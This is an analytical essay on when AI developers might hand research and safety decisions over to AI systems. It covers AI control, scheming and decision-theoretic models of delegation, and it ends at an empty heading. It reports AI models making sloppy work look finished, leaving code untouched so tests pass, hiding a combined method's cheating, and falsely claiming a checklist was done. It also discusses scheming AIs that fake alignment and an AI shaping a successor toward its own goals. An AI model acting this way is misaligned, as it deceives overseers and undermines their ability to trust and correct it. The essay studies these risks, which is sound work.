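# The cost of making an AI trustworthy enough to defer to, and why it is hard to estimate

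## What does it mean to defer to an AI's judgement?

Deferring to an AI means acting on its judgement without being able to check it. A board defers when it adopts an AI's plan and none of its members can tell a good plan from a bad one. A programmer who asks an AI for code and then runs tests is not deferring, because the tests show whether the code works. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, mostly use the word for one very large case, in which an AI developer leaves to its AIs the research, safety work and strategic decisions that its staff used to handle, including building the next generation of AIs.

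A company could come to defer to an AI by small steps. It first lets the AI write code that its engineers review. Because the code works and there is more and more of it, the engineers start to review only samples. Later the AI also designs the experiments and summarises the results for people who no longer read the logs. Then it proposes a successor, based on a design it found itself, with a long technical argument that the successor will be safe. Nobody on staff can follow the argument in the time available, but a rival is a few months behind, so the company approves the plan and thereby defers to the AI, whether or not anyone there calls it that. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a similar progression. Its imaginary company, OpenBrain, gradually becomes a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of sidelined humans, and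 a system named Agent-4, which only pretends to comply, prepares to shape its successor.

The early steps are already happening. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 455* (May 2026) that AI researchers increasingly use AI systems to write the tests and check the code as well. He also cites the evaluation group METR's measurements of the longest tasks an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

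A measurement of that kind can only cover tasks that somebody knows how to score. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects AIs to do very well on such tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), he forecast that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed half the time at software jobs worth years to decades of human labour, provided that the result was easy to verify and the job needed few new ideas. For AIs to succeed 90% of the time, he expected the jobs to be more like hours or days of labour.

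Other work has no such test. Examples include judging whether a safety argument is sound, setting a company's overall strategy towards AI risk, and deciding how hard an AI may press a government when it lobbies for a safer policy. People cannot reliably grade work on these hard-to-check tasks, and a bad answer can look as good as a right one for a long time.

Whether to defer to an AI depends partly on what it is trying to do. An AI is aligned to the extent that it tries to do what its developers intend, even when nobody will grade the work. An AI is scheming if it pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other goals later. A scheming AI does as well on tests as an honest one, possibly better, because looking good is part of its plan. An AI can also fall short without deceiving anyone, by putting less effort into ungraded work or by trying hard and judging badly.

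### From supervised use to full deference

Greenblatt's main essay on the subject, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, describes a range in how much a developer relies on its AIs and how much control it gives up. At one end, the developer treats its AIs as untrusted, assumes they are scheming, and arranges its monitoring and safeguards so that the AIs could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Researchers call this approach AI control. At the other end, under full deference, the developer relies on the AIs for everything and has given up control, so it would be in serious trouble if the AIs turned out to want power for themselves.

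Partial deference covers the wide range between no deference and full deference. A company might let AIs decide some hard-to-check matters while people keep working on others, with weak safeguards that would catch some kinds of misalignment but not the worst. For instance, it might trust its AIs with everything except strategy, which people would handle until a later generation of AIs was fit to take it on. Redwood Research expects deference on particular tasks to become important well before anyone defers fully.

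Full deference means letting AIs do virtually all of the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, handling dangers from outside the company, and setting strategy. Greenblatt pictures thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI instances, each running for months at perhaps fifty times human speed, with almost no human interference. Each instance would do the equivalent of a decade or two of human work. He still wants people to have final authority, so the AIs should accept correction and shutdown, and should leave long-run questions, such as how humanity ought to govern the Earth, to humans.

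Handoff is the point at which full deference begins, and it may be hard to notice when it comes. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by Greenblatt and a co-author in which a responsible company in the lead pauses, works on its AIs, and then hands off deliberately. In practice, they expect companies instead to keep raising capability until their staff are too slow to track what is happening, and to slide into deference without having decided on it. They think this is worse than a deliberate handoff, which makes sense because a company that never notices the handoff has no occasion to ask whether its AIs are ready.

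### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft posted for comment, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AIs in a position to ruin them and rely on the AIs not to do it. They hand off decisions when the AIs in effect choose, even if a human still signs off on the choice.

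People already hand off both trust and decisions to AIs in small, everyday ways. Someone who lets Anthropic's Claude write most of a codebase has handed off a little trust, because Claude could insert security holes they wouldn't notice. Someone who accepts whatever file structure Claude suggests, unless it is obviously absurd, has handed off some decisions.

Kokotajlo takes his large-scale examples from *AI 2027*. In September 2027, OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to design and align its successor, Agent-5. This is a handoff of trust, because Agent-4 appears loyal, but if it isn't, it may end up controlling the whole world. In a different branch, in July 2028, an AI named Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee could object, but it has learned that whenever it does, the AI patiently explains why the objection is wrong. Kokotajlo compares the committee to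 a child king with a trusted vizier. The king still has the formal authority, but someone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

People can have good reason to trust an AI and still not want to hand it their decisions. Kokotajlo gives the example of a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be completely honest and willing to obey every instruction, yet still take risks that the board would never take. The reverse is conceivable, with AIs making all the big decisions under safeguards strict enough to stop them from seizing power, but he finds it hard to imagine. He therefore expects people to hand off trust first and decisions later, possibly much later. He guesses that those in charge will hand off trust too early, while the risk is still high, and decisions too late, because having a "human in the loop" feels safe.

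One commenter on the draft called the concepts slippery, arguing that a company's employees could wreck it if they all chose to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether power sits with one AI or with many competing ones. Kokotajlo conceded that the analogy left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms. The objection seriously weakens any attempt to date the handoff of trust. It weakens the distinction itself less, and the distinction still helps explain what is missing when a company says it is safe because a human approves every decision.

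Greenblatt, also in the comments on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, said that by deference he means roughly a complete handoff of decisions, at least on safety matters within an AI company. He also rejected Kokotajlo's first approximation, that people should hand off trust only to trustworthy AIs. He argued that it could be right to give up control while there was still a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if every alternative were worse. Kokotajlo replied that he had also allowed for bad alternatives, and that he and Greenblatt did not disagree much in substance.

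### Why anyone would defer

The first pressure to defer is speed. Redwood Research suggests that AIs no more intelligent than top human experts might run more than thirty times faster. Suppose that reviewing a piece of research takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. One such AI would then produce enough work in a week to occupy a reviewer for three weeks, and a developer would be running thousands of them. A company that insists on understanding each step can move only as fast as its reviewers. According to Greenblatt, control stops being feasible once AIs are sufficiently capable, so the cautious option eventually disappears.

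The company also faces exogenous risk, which is danger from outside the project, such as a reckless competitor whose AI goes wrong, a hostile state, or terrorists who misuse AI. A developer's lead time is how long it can delay before a rival or another outside danger overtakes it. The AI 2040 roadmap plans for a scenario in which the lead is one to twelve months, according to its *Distillation*.

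A lead of that size might be comfortable if AI progress were slow. But these writers worry about a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve the software that makes AIs, on a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement speeds up the next. Nobody knows how far this loop would run before it stopped. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites an estimate by the research group Forethought of a roughly 60% chance that full automation of AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one. The estimate is a judgement about something that has never happened, but if it is about right, a developer that spent a few months on human review could forgo as much progress as used to take a year or more.

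Greenblatt writes that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of its plan, because the plan assumes so few resources for safety. Kokotajlo would rather end the race. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China that would forbid rapid, AI-driven leaps in AI research and delay superintelligence until around 2040.

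Still, developers have planned for some form of deference for years. In 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to solve the alignment problem within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, as its co-leader explained in AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* likewise argued that a developer could build an AI researcher to finish the job of making a safe superhuman AI. This would be enough if the AI researcher could do the job as well as people would have and was, among other things, at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold them to account.

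*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* reports that most frontier companies now say they intend to automate some safety work, and asks how anyone could trust the AI that does it. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* asked how people could train an AI to report good alignment arguments honestly if they cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. Any answer will take work, and that work will use up some of the developer's lead over its competitors.

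### What it costs before handoff and after

The idea that making AI safe adds cost is older, and it used to be called the "alignment tax". *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* defines this tax as the additional cost of making a system safe, and traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano, both early writers on AI alignment. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, split it into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment, measured by the extra computing needed to recover it. If a model always needs two attempts to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, his rough guess was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment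 causes, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the tools existed. Leike thought that an AI doing alignment research could tolerate a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times, since it has no customers to lose, but that delay would still hurt if alignment fell behind capability. Some later writers doubt that alignment has to be a cost at all. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method made models less toxic, and companies adopted it because it also made them more useful.

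InstructGPT's developers could look at its answers and judge them. A developer that defers to AIs needs its lead over rivals for two periods of work, and people can supervise only the first. Preparation time is the part of the lead that the developer spends before handoff on aligning and testing the first AIs it will defer to. The reserve is the part left for those AIs to use afterwards. They need it because each more capable successor also has to be aligned. Greenblatt measures this continuing work by how much effort it takes away from capability, and it competes with the need to stay ahead of rivals.

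Redwood Research advises spending most of the lead before handoff and keeping some for the AIs to use afterwards, and the roadmap divides it the same way. More time in one part can partly make up for less in the other. If the preparation was hasty, the developer can tell its AIs to be very cautious about building successors, and they will then need a longer reserve. This works only if the AIs start out good enough to improve their successors, so a longer reserve does not help if they are scheming or their judgement is too poor.

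If a developer has a nine-month lead and spends seven months on preparation, two months remain (the numbers are invented). If the AIs then find that they need three months to align their first successor properly, they must either gain another month, perhaps by persuading governments to slow the rivals down, or proceed with less care than the work requires.

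## Why is capability not enough to earn deference?

If AIs became trustworthy just by becoming capable, a developer could skip most of the preparation before handoff. Some alignment comes with capability, because a more capable AI is less likely to misunderstand its instructions. The alignment margin is the additional alignment an AI needs before people can trust its judgement. If the margin were zero, making an AI trustworthy enough to defer to would take no more work than making it capable, which companies are doing anyway. Redwood Research treats alignment and capability as separate requirements. Whether they are separate depends a good deal on how many decisions the AI will make.

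### A single decision

Economists have long studied when a person with authority should leave a choice to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. In a simple version of the problem, a person has to set a number, such as a budget, and the right value depends on facts she doesn't know. Her loss is the square of the distance between the number chosen and the right one, which economists call quadratic loss, so an error of 2 gives a loss of 4 and an error of 10 gives a loss of 100.

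If she decides alone, the best she can do is pick the average of the values she considers possible. Her expected loss is then the variance, s², where s is the typical size of her error. A fully informed delegate knows the right value but has a bias, and always sets the number too high by an amount b. This costs her b² every time. She should therefore delegate when b is smaller than s. (The model assumes that she can't just subtract b afterwards, for instance because the delegate acts directly.)

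If s is 10, her average loss from deciding alone is 100. A delegate with a bias of 4 reduces the loss to 16, so she should delegate even though she knows every answer will be wrong in the same direction. If the bias is 12, delegating raises the loss to 144, and she should decide herself.

In a single decision, a person can accept more bias from a delegate with better information, which counts against the idea that the alignment requirement is independent of capability. Suppose her own errors have a typical size of 10, and the delegate has bias b and honest errors of typical size e, for a total loss of b² + e². A delegate whose errors are as large as hers is not worth using if it has any bias. If its errors shrink to 8, she can accept a bias of up to 6, and if they shrink to zero, she can accept a bias of up to 10.

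But the bias she can tolerate has a limit, which depends on her ignorance rather than the delegate's ability. Once the delegate knows everything relevant, she still loses b² however capable it becomes. Only a worse alternative can raise the limit further, since s² stands for whatever she loses by not delegating. Redwood Research uses the term "indifference point" for the level at which deferring to AIs is only just better than the alternatives, and warns that deferring there could be extremely risky if time is running out. A developer with a reckless rival close behind might reasonably accept a bias of 12 because its loss from keeping the decision is now more than 144, even though its AI is no safer than it was before the rival appeared.

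The model also assumes she knows b, but a developer can only guess at what its AI wants. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the bias is 4 and a 10% chance that it is 40, because the AI may be scheming (these numbers are invented). The expected loss from delegating is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 1,600, or about 174, so she should not delegate. She breaks even when the chance that the bias is 40 is about 5%. If evidence lowered that chance to 2%, the expected loss would fall to about 48 and she should delegate, even though the AI had not changed. Assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence in an AI's alignment, is therefore worth funding separately from alignment itself.

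### Every decision

Philosophers working on the theory of rational deference have asked a stricter question, which is when a person should be willing to let an expert make any decision for her. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) traces one of the theory's main results to Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger. Under standard conditions, a person who would adopt an expert's probabilities on learning them would also willingly let the expert decide. Other philosophers showed that she is willing exactly when she expects the expert's probabilities to be more accurate than her own.

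Dorst and colleagues (2021) then found a weaker condition that is enough, which they call total trust. If the person learns that the expert expects a quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. For example, if she learns that the expert expects a project to make a profit of at least a million dollars, she must also expect at least a million. The same must hold for every quantity and every amount. They proved that she prefers to delegate in every possible decision if, and only if, she trusts the expert in this way.

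Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a world that can be in one of two states, A or B. A person thinks each is equally likely. An expert gives the true state a probability of 80% if it is A and 90% if it is B. Either of them can bet on a state, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. If the person bets for herself, she expects to gain nothing. The expert always bets on the true state, so she expects to gain 1 by delegating.

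All of this assumes that the expert wants what the person deferring wants. Herrmann and colleagues drop that assumption. Their model has a finite list of possible states of the world, each of which includes what the AI believes and values. An act has a consequence in each state. The person and the AI each choose the act with the highest expected utility according to their own beliefs and values. Delegating every decision to the AI is rational for the person if, for any set of available acts, she expects the AI's choice to turn out at least as well as any act she could pick herself.

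Their Theorem 3.4 gives the condition for this. If she would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, the AI must strictly prefer it too. This must hold for every pair of acts and every set of beliefs and values the AI might turn out to have. So whenever the AI thinks one event more probable than another, she must think the first at least as probable as the second once she knows the AI's beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment.

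The theorem requires the AI to be certain of its own beliefs and values. The extended version of the paper, which Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, adds three conditions. For any two available acts, there must also be an act that matches one of them in some states and the other in the rest. Some acts must guarantee a fixed consequence, and the person must prefer one of these consequences to another. When the AI is indifferent between two acts, it must be possible for it to choose either.

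The proof constructs a decision that exposes the disagreement. Suppose that she would choose act A if she knew the AI's beliefs and values, while the AI would choose act B. The proof modifies both acts so that they keep their original results in the states where the AI has those beliefs and values, and have the same results as each other in all other states. The AI knows its own beliefs and values, so it considers only the states where the acts differ, and it picks the modified B. She would have done better with the modified A, and the other states can't make up for this because both acts have the same results there. So there is at least one decision that she should have made herself.

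The same trick works on the delegate with a bias of 4. If it is offered two ready-made settings, one exactly right whatever the facts are and the other exactly 4 too high, its bias makes it pick the one that is too high. She could choose correctly without any information, so the delegate's knowledge doesn't help her. In the original decision, its information reduced her loss by 100 and its bias added 16, so she was better off deferring. Here the bias still adds 16, but the information no longer reduces her loss. A delegate with a bias of 0.4 would also fail, though it would add much less to her loss.

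When someone delegates a single decision, or a known mixture of decisions, a large bias can be acceptable because the gains from the AI's information can outweigh the losses from its bias. But if delegation has to be right in every decision, almost no bias is acceptable, because in some decisions only the bias matters.

A developer can't use the theorem to work out how much alignment its AI needs. The theorem covers idealised agents with stable preferences, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge real AI systems may lack. They argue that opaque systems would make the problem harder, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The larger difficulty is that the theorem counts artificial decisions that nobody will face. A developer can accept an AI that would choose slightly worse than its staff in some contrived case if it does much better in the cases that arise.

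### How far capability can make up for misalignment

Delegating a narrower range of decisions to an AI can make sense even when the person disagrees with it a lot. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a person will have to accept or refuse a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The AI will say either 60% or 40%, but she thinks it is so underconfident that rain is certain if it says 60% and dry weather is certain if it says 40%. She never does worse by letting the AI decide than by relying on her own 50% estimate. Yet if it says 60% and the bet costs 90 cents, the AI will refuse the bet when she would want to accept it.

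A capable AI may also have options that people lack, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. They imagine two people with the same beliefs and values who can each choose whether to open boxes containing gains or losses. One has access to three boxes, and the other has access to the same three and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, the first person earns about 0.67 per box on average and the second earns 1.9. The first person would benefit from delegating to the second, even for a modest fee. In the extreme case, she could gain even from a delegate who was trying to harm her, as long as the worst the delegate could do was better for her than the best she could do herself.

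Another example from Herrmann and colleagues contains a mistake. Opening a box brings either a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225, and a risk-averse expert has a clue about which. They conclude that the box's owner should delegate to the expert even though this costs her a $50 fee. The extended version lists the outcomes in twelve equally likely cases, and the average is a loss of about $2, even if she pays the fee only when the expert opens the box. She would do better to leave it shut and lose nothing. Without any fee she would gain about $23 on average, and the published score reflects this case. The example therefore supports tolerating a difference in attitudes to risk, but not when delegating costs $50.

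Unlike a bet on rain, full deference includes some decisions that resemble the artificial pair in the proof, though not every conceivable decision. The clearest example is the design of a successor. Suppose two designs are equally capable, but one will go on accepting correction from people while the other will pursue the current AI's own goals. If the AI prefers the second design, its knowledge doesn't help people here, however much it knows. An AI that runs a company's research can also do far more damage than its developers would have done by themselves. The condition under which a hostile delegate is still worth having therefore clearly fails.

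So the margin depends on how much the developer hands over. For a limited task, a capable AI with moderately different aims may be worth deferring to. As the developer also hands over strategy and the design of successors, capability makes up for less and less of the difference in aims. This conclusion relies on a judgement about which decisions will come up after the handoff, and that judgement can't come from the formal work.

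The model also leaves out the possibility that bias grows with capability. Redwood Research expects less capable AIs to be less likely to scheme. It also expects them to be easier to align in general, because people can oversee them more easily on a given task. It suspects that beyond some level, more capability makes it harder to get AIs that pursue people's interests on hard-to-check work, even leaving scheming aside. It calls this uncertain because the effect depends on how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Still, this is one reason it wants to hand off to AIs only a little above the minimum handoff capability, the lowest general capability at which handoff would work if the AI were also aligned.

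### What AIs do when the work is hard to check

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt describes his work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He reports that they often seem to try to make their work look good while doing something sloppy or incomplete, which he calls apparent-success-seeking. They skip the awkward parts of a large task and then report that they have finished it, and they play down problems when they describe what they did. On very difficult tasks, they quite often cheat without making that clear.

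In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it added no interruptions. It called this an "additive approach". The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In another case, several AIs worked separately on the same problem, and Greenblatt asked a further AI to combine their methods. One of the methods had got its good results by blatant cheating. The AI that combined them didn't point this out until he asked, when it said so immediately. By then he had wasted time on the combined version.

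Greenblatt also tried using AIs to check each other. A second AI, told not to trust the first one's account, usually gave a reasonable picture in simple cases. In harder cases, the first AI's write-up sometimes convinced it that the work was fine, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He also required an AI to state that it had completed a whole checklist before it could stop, and sometimes it made this statement falsely. He estimates that checks tailored to particular faults removed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

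He also says the AIs hardly seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual research and some kinds of writing. This fault matters more for deference. Redwood Research attributes apparent-success-seeking mainly to training that rewards AIs for work nobody can grade well. If the grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both equally, and the second is often easier to produce. In terms of the quadratic model, bias may be largest on the questions where people know least and so have the most to gain from delegating.

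This account is limited evidence because it is mostly one person's experience with two models from one company, and he uses them in unusual ways, leaving them to work alone for long periods on very hard tasks. He gives few counts and no controlled comparisons. On some tasks he saw cheating in well over half of the attempts, but he isn't sure how widely that applies. He also can't always tell whether an AI was careless or just not capable enough. People have told him that OpenAI's Codex has less of a problem with overselling. His observations show that quite capable AIs can have this fault, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is and no evidence of how much it would cost to remove.

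Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that these particular faults will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost entirely gone. Commenters on the post pointed out that Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, was already better in some of these respects. But Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.

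One reply came from an employee of an AI company who had been inclined to call current AIs "pretty aligned". The employee pointed out that current AIs don't seem to do several things people had feared, such as scheming or seeking power consistently across situations. The faults Greenblatt describes look more like crude habits than strategy, which makes them easier to detect. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought it only a modest reason for optimism. He said that in 2024 he would have given only about a 2% chance that AIs as capable as Anthropic's later Mythos Preview would be scheming, so he had not expected to see it yet. The employee came away thinking that current AIs were more misaligned than they had believed, and did not consider them aligned enough to automate alignment research.

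The disagreement is therefore mostly about later AIs. Redwood Research names several possible futures, and Greenblatt thinks "Slopolis" is the most likely around the time AIs fully automate AI research. In Slopolis, very capable AIs produce poor work that looks good wherever people find it hard to check. In "Easyland", training has worked. In "Lurkville", the AIs are scheming and nobody has caught them. A developer in Lurkville may see the same things it would see in Easyland. Even a long record of good results wouldn't settle which one it was in, unless the AIs were too weak to hide their scheming.

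### AIs that try hard and get it wrong

Another commenter on the post argued that innocent incompetence may be the more serious obstacle. Carelessness and overselling show up even on fairly easy tasks, so users notice them and developers work on them. If developers succeed and their AIs really do try to do what people want, the AIs might still be unable to solve hard alignment problems, and might produce flawed solutions that convince both people and the AIs themselves. This failure would be harder to notice because the AIs would show no bad behaviour.

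In the quadratic model, this is a delegate with no bias but with honest errors of, say, 11. The person would lose 121 by delegating, which is more than the 100 they would lose by deciding alone. A developer that had tested only for bias would delegate and be worse off. The objection is strong. It shows that filling the alignment margin would not be enough, and that a high score on checkable work is weak evidence of good judgement elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the margin is unnecessary.

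It also makes Greenblatt's observations harder to interpret, since some of what looks like misalignment may be a lack of skill. Asking the AI directly can sometimes separate the two. He once had AIs write a set of questions that were each supposed to take several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. The AI showed him examples without mentioning the flaw, then spotted it at once when he asked whether there were any issues. It evidently had the skill to see the problem, though it is less clear why it hadn't mentioned it. But if the flaw is in a theory of how to align a superhuman AI, nobody may know what to ask, and the AI may sincerely answer that it sees no problem.

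Alignment limits the damage that incompetence can do, because an AI that honestly reports its doubts lets people slow down or get a second opinion. Greenblatt says he almost never sees current AIs express uncertainty about the quality of their own work. But even an honest AI can't report doubts it doesn't have, so honesty doesn't help when it is confidently wrong. In that case, the AI lacks a particular kind of capability that developers can't easily measure.

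### Will commercial pressure supply the margin?

Companies have their own reasons to fix much of this. Customers don't want AIs that claim to have finished work they haven't done, and developers need reliable AIs to automate their own research. Greenblatt expects the faults that are easy to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly. In its essay on deference, Redwood Research suggests that ordinary commercial incentives will at least partly deal with many of the difficulties of preparing for handoff, probably including some of the hardest.

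Commercial pressure is best at correcting faults that show up quickly. If an AI writes a broken program, the customer finds out within minutes and complains, and the company can train the next model to do better. But there may be no complaint if the AI writes a subtly mistaken argument about how to align its successor. How much safety research benefits from this pressure therefore depends on how companies fix the faults they can see. Redwood Research outlines four ways they might do it.

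| How a company gets better work from its AIs | Likely effect on hard-to-check safety work |
|---|---|
| It collects good grades for the fairly checkable tasks that matter to its capability research | Little, except where safety work resembles ordinary machine-learning research |
| It organises its research around measures that are easy to check | None |
| It develops better ways to supervise work on which people mostly agree | Helps with some of it, but falls well short of what deference needs |
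| It finds general methods that carry good behaviour over to tasks nobody can grade | Mostly or fully solves the problem if the AIs aren't scheming, but does little by default if they are |

Only the last of these four would supply most of the margin, and a company can earn a lot of money from the other three. Greenblatt thinks commercial incentives might help considerably without solving the problem.

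Some commenters on the post thought that commercial pressure would improve AI on slightly more tasks than the post suggested. One observed that a strategy memo nobody can judge today may be easy to judge in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed, and that companies could collect this feedback and train on it. Another thought that users would notice if their programs became more pleasant to use, even if they couldn't say why. Both points seem right, and they shrink the set of tasks that commercial pressure won't improve, but they don't eliminate it. The commenter who suggested waiting for results conceded that experts may still disagree about an alignment research programme after two years. Even six months is a long wait for a developer whose lead may be shorter than that.

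Commercial pressure could also make some dangers worse. A company might train its AIs on real work for customers to make them more useful. Redwood Research warns that this could teach the AIs to care about apparent success over longer periods, including whether anyone ever catches them cheating. Companies also tend to keep the training methods that produce well-behaved products, but this doesn't filter out a scheming AI, because it would behave well in the product too.

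If AIs become reliable at the work that customers pay for but stay poor at conceptual research, capability will advance faster than the ability to align later AIs. A developer will then need a more capable, and therefore riskier, AI to get the same amount of useful safety work. Greenblatt advises safety researchers to leave the everyday faults in software work to the companies and concentrate on the tasks that are hardest to check.

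## What would have to be shown before deferring, and what would showing it take?

Before a developer can find out whether its AIs are fit to defer to, it has to decide how good they need to be. In Redwood Research's essay on deference, Greenblatt admits that nobody really knows what level would be enough, so he uses top human experts in AI safety as the standard. The AIs should have comparable judgement and research ability, and should try about as hard as those experts would.

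### The alignment target

Scheming rules out deference, because full deference gives a scheming AI the opportunity it was waiting for. An AI that isn't scheming still needs good judgement on tasks that give it little feedback, such as choosing between research directions that could take years to produce results. It also has to use that judgement when nobody will grade its work.

The AIs must also be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from people. In Greenblatt's definition, they answer to a particular group of people or a human-run institution. They follow its orders and tell it the truth, and it can rewrite their guidelines or shut them down. They don't obstruct or manipulate it, and they try to prevent other AIs, including the ones they build, from doing so. Greenblatt doesn't specify who should be in charge. He prefers corrigible AIs to AIs that pursue whatever they think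 is best for humanity, because people who can still correct their AIs keep their options open.

All of this has to last for the equivalent of years or decades of human work. Over that time the AIs will learn new things, reflect on their situation and influence one another, and a large group of them could talk itself into a delusion. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AIs to safely match top experts for a period such as a month, and that extending this to a decade is easier. The guess matters a lot because a developer can test a month of work far more easily than a decade of it.

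Greenblatt mostly rejects the objection that AI safety researchers disagree too much for their level of judgement to be good enough. He thinks AIs with judgement like that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be good enough, though these four disagree with each other a great deal. Poor judgement within this range might make the work five times slower, but he expects experiments to settle many of the disagreements, and there would be enough AI labour to pursue several views at once. His point about experiments helps less with questions of strategy, where there may be none to run. He also points out that human researchers doing the work would face the same problem. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants humans to do the work instead, but it doesn't show that either group would succeed.

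### The capability target

An AI at minimum handoff capability could take over AI research and technical safety work if its developer had aligned it and fixed any narrow weaknesses. But an AI could reach that level while scheming. The AI 2040 roadmap's default plan is to stop raising general capability at that level and get the AIs ready for handoff.

A more capable AI would finish its work sooner after handoff, but Greenblatt thinks this would rarely justify the extra risk, because people's preparation takes longer than the AI's work. Suppose people need four months to prepare, and the AIs then do work that would take a person 20 months. At 20 times human speed, the AIs need one month, for a total of five. At 500 times human speed, they need about a day, and the total is still just over four months. The more capable AI would probably also be harder to align, and the extra alignment work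 could easily take up the month it saved.

It isn't clear exactly which abilities handoff requires. Greenblatt worries that the AIs might need to learn unfamiliar subjects from as little experience as top human experts do. An AI that learned this efficiently could train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime, and might soon be superhuman at most things. If deference requires such efficient learning, even the least capable AI worth deferring to would be very dangerous. He guesses that it doesn't, because AIs can compensate with more data and other advantages, but he isn't confident.

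### The basin of good deference

The AIs may not have to meet the full standard at the start. If they can make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves, and the successors do the same, the situation improves without further help from people. Greenblatt calls such a starting state a basin of good deference. It extends an older idea, the basin of corrigibility, in which a sufficiently corrigible AI helps people make it more corrigible. Greenblatt's version also requires the AIs to be competent and wise enough to avoid catastrophic mistakes along the way.

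A calculation with invented numbers shows why the starting state matters. Suppose the first AIs have 20 serious flaws, and each new generation inherits the flaws of the last and adds 10 more. Before each new generation is released, the previous one finds and removes some share of the new generation's flaws. If it removes half, the number falls from 20 to 15, then to 12.5, and eventually settles at 10. If it removes only a tenth, the number rises from 20 to 27, then to about 33, and eventually approaches 90. The real outcome could be worse, since AIs with more flaws would probably be worse at finding them.

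The basin therefore lowers the standard for the first AIs, but the developer also has to test how well they would improve their successors. That work is hard to check, because people might see that the AIs had removed ten flaws without knowing whether they had missed five or fifty. The AIs may not know how much effort their successors need either.

Greenblatt says it's unclear whether the basin exists, how it works and how easy it is to reach, although he is fairly confident that something like it exists. If it doesn't, people could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but they couldn't rely on each generation to keep the next one trustworthy enough to defer to, so they would need a different long-term plan. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to get into. No experiment he describes has measured its size, so developers can't yet use it to calculate how much preparation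 they can safely skip.

### Ruling out whatever makes tests misleading

Greenblatt's strategy for reaching the target relies mostly on testing how AIs behave. A developer first rules out whatever would make its tests misleading, then builds the tests, and then uses them to improve its AIs. In practice these steps would overlap, because the developer would want to start testing before it is sure its AIs aren't scheming. If they are scheming, some of what it learned may not carry over to AIs that aren't.

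Scheming is the most serious way for tests to mislead, but an AI may also behave differently just because it can tell it is being tested. Outsiders may have planted material in its training data to change its behaviour. After testing, they may also find an input that turns an AI against its developer, and the effect could spread from one AI to the next. Other problems may appear only when thousands of AIs work together for a long time.

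Redwood Research's essay mostly assumes that the developer deals with scheming separately, which leaves out a large part of the work. Greenblatt thinks that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95% confident that a handoff would go well. A real schemer would try to avoid being caught and studied, so much of the effort goes into studying substitutes. Researchers train AIs to behave as they think a schemer would, or look for simpler cases that resemble scheming in some respect, and then test ways of detecting or preventing the behaviour.

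Making and studying the stand-ins takes training runs, computing power and engineering, and AIs can help with much of this. It takes longer to decide whether a method that worked on a stand-in would also work on an AI that learned to scheme without anyone intending it. More runs on the same stand-in won't settle this. Researchers have to understand why the method worked and judge whether the reason still applies, and they can't simply ask the AIs they are investigating.

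### Testing work that people can't check

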